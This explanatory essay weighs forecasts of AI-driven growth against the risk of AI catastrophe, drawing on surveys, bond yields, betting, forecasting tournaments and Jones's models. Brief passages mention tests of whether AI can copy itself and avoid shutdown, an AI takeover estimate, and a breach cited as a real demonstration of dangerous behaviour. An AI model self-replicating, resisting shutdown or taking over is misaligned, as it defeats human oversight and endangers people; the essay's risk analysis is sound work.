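In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults through the polling company Morning Consult. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. Instead of asking about GDP, they put these answers into their economic model.

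Of the respondents, 24% thought AI could already build and maintain a software product. 52% expected that by 2030 it would be able to run a small online business with no employees, and 39% expected it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then. Another 40% thought it would never make one. The median respondent expected AI to master six of the eight tasks by 2030, people to use it for 40% of what it could do, and a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation.

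The median result was an economy 8.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, close to the model's substantial scenario. Spread over five years, that would raise average growth from 2% to about 3.7%. But when Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth over the same years, the median answer was 2.4%. The surveys used different samples and were more than five months apart, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests people may expect a good deal from AI without working out what it would mean for the whole economy. The model could also be wrong, since it leaves out recessions and other setbacks that people may have had in mind.

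Responses varied widely around the median. About 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time, even on tasks that suited it, while 49% thought it would at least halve the time. The middle half of the results for GDP ranged from 3% to 19%.

### From 0.07% to 30% a year

Professional forecasts vary even more. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth. The lowest was 0.07 percentage points, from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Goldman Sachs estimated 1.5 points, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh 18 points, and Epoch AI's GATE model 30 points. Dario Amodei has suggested growth of 10% to 15% a year, which falls between the Goldman Sachs estimate and Korinek and Suh's. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises planning for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas, who quote him, take to mean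 growth of 100% a year.

Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of the work Americans do and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. He estimated that if AI cuts labour costs on that work by 27%, productivity would rise by about 0.7% over the decade, after allowing for costs other than labour.

If AI could affect half of all work and firms used it for 60% of that, as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, Acemoglu's method would give about 0.45 points a year. That is more than six times his own estimate but still far below 18 or 30. To reach those figures, a forecaster also has to assume that machines can replace labour almost completely and that the economy can keep building more of them. So the range reflects disagreement about both AI and economics.

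The range also exaggerates the disagreement, because the figures measure different things. Acemoglu's figure is for productivity, while 18% and 30% are the total growth rates that two models produce under particular assumptions. Ege Erdil, who helped build GATE, has said he does not expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

### When forecasters expect AGI

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from 2028 to the second half of the century, partly because forecasters define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel uses a demanding definition: AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In results published in June 2026, the median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median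 superforecaster in 2047. Combining the experts' two answers gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part, were much earlier. In late July 2026, the median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The easier question covers a conversation test, school mathematics and an old video game. The harder one also requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car, so part of the four-year gap reflects expectations about robotics.

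Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the probability that AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%. An earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Karger and colleagues cite, had a median forecast of 2047 for AI that outperforms people at every task.

None of these dates is a forecast of economic growth. An economist in Karger's survey could agree with Metaculus that general AI will arrive by 2032 and still expect growth of 3.5% in the 2040s.

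### The interest-rate test

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations might be a better guide than survey answers. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed looking for those expectations in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) explains that people have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer or to die soon, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to persuade them to lend.

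In its simplest form, the theory gives

real interest rate = ρ + h + γ × g

where ρ is people's preference for consuming sooner, h is the annual chance of extinction and g is the growth of consumption per person. The last term, γ, measures how much people dislike having unequal consumption over time. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to people once they are twice as rich.

Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and nobody fears extinction. The real interest rate is then 3%. If everybody expected growth of 10%, it would rise to 11%. If they expected growth of 2% and a 1% annual chance of extinction, it would be 4%. A 1% annual chance adds up to a 26% chance of extinction within 30 years, so even a forecast of high extinction risk can have a modest effect on interest rates.

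Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports Halperin's rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real interest rates. Halperin thinks share prices are a much poorer guide because the two leading AI companies had not yet listed their shares, competition might leave them with small profits, and higher interest rates would reduce the present value of future earnings. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's announcement.

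By September 2026, real interest rates had risen three to four percentage points since 2021. Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about minus 1% in 2021, so the rise would put their yield at roughly 2% to 3%, far below the 11% in the example. The rise is consistent with investors expecting AGI, but central banks had also kept rates unusually low in 2021 and then raised them to fight inflation.

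### What a low interest rate can rule out

The examples above assume investors are certain about the future. If they think fast growth is possible but unlikely, the effect is much smaller. Suppose growth either stays at 2% for 30 years, or stays at 2% for ten years and then rises to 10% for the next twenty. With the same ρ and γ, the yield on a 30-year bond depends on the probability of the boom as follows.

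| Probability of the boom | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 7.2% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

Explosive growth would make investors rich, and a bond payment is worth little to people who are already rich, so bond prices depend mostly on what the payment would be worth without such growth. Current yields are therefore good evidence that investors are not nearly certain of explosive growth, but almost no evidence about whether they give it a 10% chance. A 10% chance of extinction within 30 years would be just as hard to detect, since it would add only about 0.35 percentage points to the yield.

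A catastrophe that people survive would have the opposite effect. If the government kept paying its debts while everybody else was poor, its bonds would be more valuable, so people would accept lower rates to own them. With γ at 1, a 1% annual chance of losing half of all consumption would lower the real rate by about one percentage point. That would roughly cancel the effect of a 1% annual chance of extinction, so rates could stay the same even if investors feared both.

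### How bond yields respond to new models

Andrews and Farboodi studied how yields on US government bonds changed around the dates of 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some long-term bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the new models had made investors expect faster growth.

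Many other things move bond yields, so the economists checked whether the pattern could be chance. They compared the real release dates with randomly chosen dates in the same years, left out up to three releases at a time, and allowed for other economic news. The fall in yields remained, although in some versions it was not statistically significant. It was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier. Yields did not clearly move around the other releases.

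In a simple version of their model, with γ at 2, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or an economy so rich that nobody needs to save) by 0.098 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi call these effects large. If the effects of all 30 releases were permanent and came from lower growth, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points in total, which is hard to believe when investors were investing heavily in AI over the same period.

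Yields can also fall when investors are optimistic. If the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy people who save a lot, those people will buy more bonds and push yields down. AI could also lower yields by improving the government's finances and making its debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post co-written by the finance researchers Howard Kung and James Paron, also questions whether falling yields mean investors expect slower growth.

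Andrews and Farboodi report that a follow-up by Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. This could be because investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or because of other differences between the two kinds of release.

The event study is fairly good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it does not show whether they expect AI to make most people richer.

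### Reasons to distrust the test

Investors can notice each new model and still misjudge where AI is heading. Few have experienced economic growth above 5% in a rich country, and most have little reason to study what would happen if AI automated its own research.

Even investors who foresee AGI may be unable to move the market. Someone who expects interest rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds. A 30-year bond that pays everything at the end loses about a quarter of its value when its yield rises by one percentage point, so the bet earns a large profit if the rise comes next year. If the rise takes ten years, the investor has to pay to keep the bet open all that time, and a fund's clients may leave long before it pays off. Pension funds and central banks also hold huge quantities of bonds for reasons unrelated to AI.

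Profiting from a forecast of extinction is even harder, because nobody would be alive to collect. People who expect extinction can borrow money and spend it beforehand, but banks limit how much they can borrow. People who expect a boom have a milder version of this problem, because they would already be rich when their winnings arrived and would have less use for the money.

Real rates also depend on government borrowing, ageing populations and the demand for safe assets. Earlier studies found only a weak link between real rates and growth, and sometimes a negative one. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Chow and his co-authors found a positive link across countries when they used longer-term rates. That link supports the test, but it was found at ordinary growth rates, so it may not hold at 10%.

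Corporate spending on AI suggests higher expected growth than bond yields do. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 study by Wachter and Wachter, who argue that big technology companies' investment and industry forecasts together imply high expected GDP growth, with great uncertainty. But a company may invest heavily just because it fears losing customers to a rival, even if it expects the economy to grow slowly.

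### A bet on 15% growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a public bet made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 in total on very fast growth in the United States, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it.

The fast-growth side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, counting only peaks at least a year old. Measuring from the peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count towards the population, even if statisticians one day include AI systems. Both sides adjust the stakes for inflation, and nobody has put money aside, so each side is trusting the other to pay.

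This is a high bar. The fast-growth side would lose even if output per person grew by 14% in each of the seven years from 2027 to 2033, which would make Americans two and a half times as rich. AGI could also arrive in 2032, too late to affect GDP before the deadline.

At odds of four to one, the bet is fair to somebody who gives fast growth a 20% chance. But an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person. If a boom made Albanie one and a half times as rich, and γ were 1 for him, his $100,000 of winnings would be worth only as much to him as $67,000 would be without the boom. He would then need to give fast growth at least a 27% chance for the bet to be worthwhile. MacAskill's position is different because his winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

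We can infer even less about catastrophe from the odds, because nobody would collect after one. Someone who gives fast growth 20%, ordinary growth 80% and catastrophe 0% would find the bet fair, and so would someone who gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. Both think ordinary growth is four times as likely as fast growth, and whether they find the bet fair depends only on that ratio.

In a bet on catastrophe, the sceptic pays first and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives. Suppose a pessimist who could borrow at a real rate of 3% instead accepts $100 now and promises $200 in seven years. An ordinary loan would cost $123 to repay, so the deal makes sense for the pessimist only if they see at least a 38% chance of never having to repay. The sceptic also has to trust the pessimist to save the money, and someone who doubts there will be a future has little reason to save.

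## How to estimate the probability of rare, extreme outcomes

Bets and bond yields are poor guides to the chance of a catastrophe, so most estimates come from asking people. In one of the most ambitious attempts, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, with prizes for good explanations, and tried to change one another's minds.

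The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar give these median forecasts for AI. "Experts" here means the 30 or so experts who specialised in AI.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
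| AI catastrophe, experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimated probability of human extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030. The two groups disagreed less about other dangers, and least about nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

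Months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result could soon prove them wrong. As support, it reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

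Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in human extinction.

The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. When the institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. When it gave them examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning and asked for a "1 in X" answer, the median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The wording probably affected experts and superforecasters less, because they have more practice with probabilities, but the tournament did not test this.

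### Eight weeks of argument

Some participants blamed the lack of agreement on the tournament's slow exchange of written comments. In April and May 2023 the institute tried a smaller, more intensive format with video calls. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this project, which brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

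At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic gave 0.10%. After eight weeks, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

Despite these differences, the two groups made some similar forecasts. Both gave a chance of about 90% that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Much of their disagreement is therefore about speed, as in the dispute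 over takeoff.

The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. Questions about near-term economic effects were less useful still, so even perfect GDP figures for the next few years would not resolve most of the disagreement.

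The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theoretical arguments. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is such a demonstration, although it does not resolve the question about METR. Christiano recently estimated the probability of an AI takeover within a year as nearer to 10% than to 1%. His estimate is not directly comparable with the tournament's figures, because a takeover could happen without killing people.

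### The forecasters' record on AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. On four tests of AI, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

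Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended existing trends. Both groups also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were.

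Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, which is a reason to prefer a group's estimate to one person's. But people who did well on the short-term questions had no distinctive view of the long-term risks, so we can't use their record to decide which side to believe about extinction.

After the tournament, 78 superforecasters estimated how likely extinction by 2100 would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Their median was 1%, compared with the 0.225% the same people had given for extinction from AI without that assumption. For experts, the figure rose from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who held the median view in 2022 and has since become almost certain that AGI will arrive by 2070 should have raised her forecast to about 1%, even if she thinks AGI is no more dangerous than she did then. Part of the increase may come from wording, because the later question did not require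 AI to be the cause.

### Why small probabilities are hard to check

Forecasting tournaments use proper scoring rules, which give people their best expected score when they report their true beliefs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes two common ones. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, measured in nats.

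Suppose an event has a true chance of 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. Her expected Brier penalty, compared with giving the right answer, is

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

Saying 40% when the truth is 50% costs 0.01, more than 120 times as much. A forecaster could therefore understate every small risk tenfold and still have an excellent Brier score. Her expected log penalty is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.014 nats

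which is about two-thirds of the penalty for saying 40% instead of 50%. The log score is thus much better at punishing this kind of mistake. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' and experts' probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, which look similar, but log scores of 3.8 and 2.5.

Testing forecasts of rare events takes many cases, whichever scoring rule is used. If an event has a 1% chance, it will not happen on about 99 questions out of 100, and on each of those a forecaster who said 0.1% scores slightly better than one who correctly said 1%. The chance of seeing no events in n independent cases is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. It therefore takes about 300 cases without an event to rule out a risk of 1% with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. A forecast of extinction by 2100 provides only one case, which could be scored only if extinction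 did not happen.

As a substitute, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median estimate of 0.088% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of experts, just five people, gave 0.24%. This is at best modest evidence for the lower estimates. Superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together. If everyone makes the same mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards whoever best predicts the mistaken answers.

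### When the argument may be wrong

Very small probabilities often come from an argument or a calculation, and the chance that the argument is wrong may be much larger than the risk it is supposed to measure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this point using claims that particle colliders could not destroy the Earth. Their formula is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

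Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious flaw and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it does. Then

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the original figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so checking the calculation to more decimal places would achieve nothing.

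A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases. An argument can fail in its theory or its model as well as its arithmetic. If the economic theory behind a growth forecast has a 95% chance of being adequate, the model has an 80% chance of applying it well and the calculations have a 99% chance of being right, there is a 25% chance that at least one of the three is flawed.

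A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the estimated risk in the example falls to about two in a million. If the two arguments share an assumption that has a 0.5% chance of being false, the estimated risk is still about one in 20,000. Ten reassuring studies that all assume AI cannot speed up its own research would provide little more reassurance than one.

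Uncertainty about an argument can raise a risk estimate, leave it unchanged or lower it. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who has bought a lottery ticket. The lottery might be rigged, but it is no more likely to be rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance of winning stays the same. Allowing for flaws in an argument also lowers very high estimates. If an argument makes catastrophe 99% likely, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and the risk would then be 5%, the overall probability is about 80%.

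The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. Unlike a physicist's calculation, a forecast should already include the forecaster's doubts about her own reasoning, so it should not automatically be raised a hundredfold. But an estimate that low requires her to be extremely confident either that she has made no serious mistake about AI or that the risk would be tiny even if she had. It is hard to see how anyone could have been that confident in 2022, especially someone who gave AI a 2.3% chance of the Olympiad result.

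### What a quiet year shows

Ordinary events can also change the probability of extreme ones. Suppose an analyst believes AGI has arrived or is about to, and considers three of the rival forecasts: early acceleration, gradual absorption and a late break. She calls a year quiet if growth stays below 4%. She gives a quiet year a 30% chance under early acceleration, 100% under gradual absorption and 95% under a late break, because the break has a 5% chance of coming in any given year.

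To update, she multiplies each forecast's probability by the chance of a quiet year under that forecast, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

| Forecast | Chance of a quiet year | Starting probability | After one quiet year | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early acceleration | 30% | 30% | 11.5% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Gradual absorption | 100% | 50% | 64.1% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
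| Late break | 95% | 20% | 24.4% | 25.5% | 23.6% |

One quiet year cuts the probability of early acceleration by more than half. It does little to distinguish between the other two forecasts, but the late break becomes more likely because it gains some of the probability that early acceleration loses. The chance of a break in the coming year rises from 1.0% to 1.2%. On these assumptions, people who felt safer after a quiet year would be wrong about the risk that worries them most.

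The size of the update also depends on when she expects AGI. If she thought it was still some years away, a quiet year might have a 90% chance even under early acceleration, and observing one would lower that forecast only from 30% to 28%.

She can distinguish gradual absorption from a late break only with evidence that is more likely under one than under the other. METR's finding that Anthropic's research had roughly doubled in speed might be such evidence. If she thought such a finding was twice as likely under early acceleration or a late break as under gradual absorption, her probability of a late break after the first quiet year would rise from 24% to 36%. The factor of two is a guess, but a growth figure could not have changed her estimate nearly as much.

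### Whether it happens and how bad it is

Tournament questions usually ask whether an event will happen. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that skill at answering them can be very different from skill at judging how large the resulting gain or loss will be. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), he calls a forecast binary if it has only two possible results. A forecast of who will win a presidential election is binary, but a forecast of the election's effect on the economy is not.

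In a bell curve, results at least three standard deviations above the average are on average only 3.3 above it, so anyone who knows how often they occur also knows roughly how large they are. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme values are common enough to dominate averages. A standard example is the Pareto distribution, where the average loss above a threshold is α/(α − 1) times that threshold, and a lower α means a fatter tail. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance of a loss above $1 billion. If α is 3, such losses average $1.5 billion and add $15 million to the expected loss. If α is 1.1, they average $11 billion and add $110 million, even though the 1% forecast is just as accurate.

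Taleb goes further, arguing that in some conditions a good record on binary forecasts may be a bad sign. A fund might earn $1 in 99 years out of 100 and lose $200 in the other. A manager who predicts a profit every year would be right 99% of the time, but the fund would lose about $1 a year on average. Similarly, a forecaster who has never predicted a disaster can look just as accurate until one happens.

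Tournaments can address part of this objection by including questions about several sizes of event, as the 2022 tournament did. A forecaster who agreed with both of the median superforecaster's figures for 2100 would see a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 0.38% chance of extinction. The first figure alone puts the expected loss from such events between 0.2% of humanity, if each killed only a tenth of people, and 2.1%, if each killed everyone. The second raises the lower limit to about 0.6%. If the forecaster also gave a 1% chance to losing at least half of humanity, the range would narrow to between 0.8% and 1.6%. A set of yes-or-no questions can therefore describe size quite well, at least when there is a natural maximum.

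The same figures suggest that the two groups disagree more about whether an AI catastrophe will happen than about how severe it would be. The superforecasters' median forecasts imply that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and the experts' imply about 25%. But asking more questions does not produce more evidence. Taleb is right that a good record on elections and test scores is little evidence of good judgment about the most extreme cases. The tournament's results give no reason to doubt this, since short-term accuracy had no relation to views on extinction.

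### Learning from an inconclusive experiment

Experiments can measure one step on the way to a catastrophe. For example, researchers can test whether AI helps novices do some of the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. Such a trial can easily be inconclusive, because few novices succeed at difficult biology with or without AI.

Suppose that 5% of novices succeed without AI, and that in a trial 7 out of 100 succeed with it. This increase is not statistically significant, but it is very little evidence that AI doesn't help. If AI doubled the success rate to 10%, exactly seven successes would be 0.84 times as likely as if AI had no effect. If AI raised the rate fivefold, to 25%, seven or fewer successes would be almost impossible.

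The effect on a tail estimate depends on how much of the risk came from each possibility. Suppose an analyst puts the annual chance of a serious attack by novices at 0.1% without AI, and assumes this chance rises in proportion to the novices' success rate.

| Effect of AI on success | Probability before the trial | Probability after the trial | Annual risk of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 72% | 0.1% |
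| Doubles it | 30% | 28% | 0.2% |
| Raises it fivefold | 5% | Almost 0% | 0.5% |
| Overall annual risk | 0.15% | 0.13% | |

The trial should lower her estimate from 0.15% to 0.13%. Most of that drop comes from ruling out the fivefold effect, which she had already thought unlikely. Treating "no significant effect" as "no effect" would lower the estimate too far, to 0.10%.

The result also goes out of date. If developers release a much better model, and she gives it a 10% chance of raising success fivefold, her estimate rises to about 0.165%, higher than before the trial. Skilled biologists are the people most likely to succeed, and a trial with them might give different results.

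### Putting an estimate together

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends putting numbers on rare, extreme outcomes, which some people would rather not do. It argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. It points out that the engineers who warned about the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on.

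One way to begin is to divide the future into a few scenarios, then estimate how likely each is and how dangerous it would be. The figures below are invented estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035.

| Scenario | Probability | Chance of catastrophe in that scenario | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays short of AGI | 30% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| AGI spreads gradually | 50% | 2% | 1.0% |
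| AI research feeds on itself | 20% | 15% | 3.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 4.0% |

Three-quarters of the risk comes from the least likely scenario, which the median forecast would leave out. The table also shows where people disagree, which a single number does not show. Someone who estimates 0.5% may doubt that the feedback loop will happen or may think that people would control it, and changing each view would take different evidence.

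Each input should have a range. Suppose the chance of a feedback loop is between 10% and 30%, the danger in that case is between 5% and 30%, and the danger of gradual AGI is between 0.5% and 5%. If the chance of gradual AGI stays at 50% and the chance that AI stays short of AGI makes up the remainder, the total danger runs from about 0.8% to 12%. That range is much more informative than "4%". The margin of error around a survey's median measures something different, and it can be narrow just because many people took part, even if each of them is very unsure.

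When experts disagree as much as they did in 2023, the method of combining their views matters as much as the views. The simple average of 20% and 0.12% is 10%, which mostly reflects the worried side. Another common method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives 1.7%, because it lets someone who is confident of safety lower the result a lot. A more transparent approach is to state how likely each side's way of thinking is to be right and weight its estimate accordingly. An analyst who gives the worried side a 20% chance of being right gets 4.1%, and readers who trust that side more or less can redo the calculation with their own weights.

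Conditional forecasts are especially useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, points out that a 20% chance of an event is of little use to governments unless they also know whether their actions would change it. Forecasters should therefore estimate the risk with and without a particular policy. They should also say in advance what evidence would change their estimates, and by how much. These answers have to be consistent. If a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and would raise it to 3.4% after a warning sign that she thinks has a 20% chance of appearing, she must be prepared to lower it to 0.4% if the sign does not appear.

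One of RAND's suggested triggers for rethinking longer timelines is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026. The two measures may differ, but an analyst using the table above could decide now how much to raise her 20% probability for the feedback loop if the share reaches half. If she raised it to 30% and lowered gradual AGI to 40%, her total would rise from 4.0% to 5.3%, regardless of GDP growth that year.

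## How to weigh growth against catastrophe in a decision

Even if a government knew that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 4%, what it should do about AI would still depend on how much people would gain from the technology, how they value those gains compared with their lives, and whether waiting would make it safer.

### How much risk would growth justify?

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the "weak links" argument about bottlenecks, modelled the trade-off between growth and extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses the number of years, T, to run it. Consumption then reaches e^(gT) times today's level, and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT), where g is the growth rate and δ is the annual risk. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger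 come at once and that the survivors then enjoy the higher consumption for ever.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula for the well-being, or utility, that a person gets each year:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

Here c is consumption, with today's level equal to 1, and a higher γ means extra consumption loses value faster. When γ is 1, the second term becomes ln c. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes living better than death. Jones chooses ū to match American estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year.

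Each extra year of AI use raises consumption by a fraction g but carries a probability δ of losing everything. Society should therefore stop using AI once a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, that ratio is 10.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
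| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead, society should not run the AI at all, whatever γ is, because the ratio is then only 5 and a year of life is already worth 6. Jones says his risk figures are "completely made up", so the table is useful mainly for showing how much the decision depends on them and on γ.

When γ is 2, the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. People today have a utility of 6, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, so they have much more to lose than to gain. When γ is 1, utility has no upper limit. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so a big enough boom can justify almost any risk.

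In a second model, the danger comes all at once when society starts using AI, and without AI the economy grows at an ordinary 2% a year. The table gives the largest extinction risk that society should accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
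| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If consumption would otherwise stay the same, raising utility from 6 to 7 would justify a one-in-seven risk. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk is half as large, which gives the 7.1%.

Longer lives matter far more than extra consumption, because a tenth car adds little to a rich person's life, while an extra decade is worth about as much as the one before. Jones supposes that AI cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. In his model, society discounts the future by 1% a year plus the death rate, so the discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. This makes the future a third more valuable and would by itself justify a 25% risk of catastrophe.

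If society hardly discounts the future, the acceptable risk with γ at 2 and infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when AI does not lengthen lives, but rises to 91% when it does. Few people would take that gamble, but the model reaches 91% because it adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live, and longer lives make the population grow faster permanently. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. As Jones acknowledges, many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk.

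### How much to spend on safety

Society can also pay to reduce the danger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US agencies use when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person. He also points out that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

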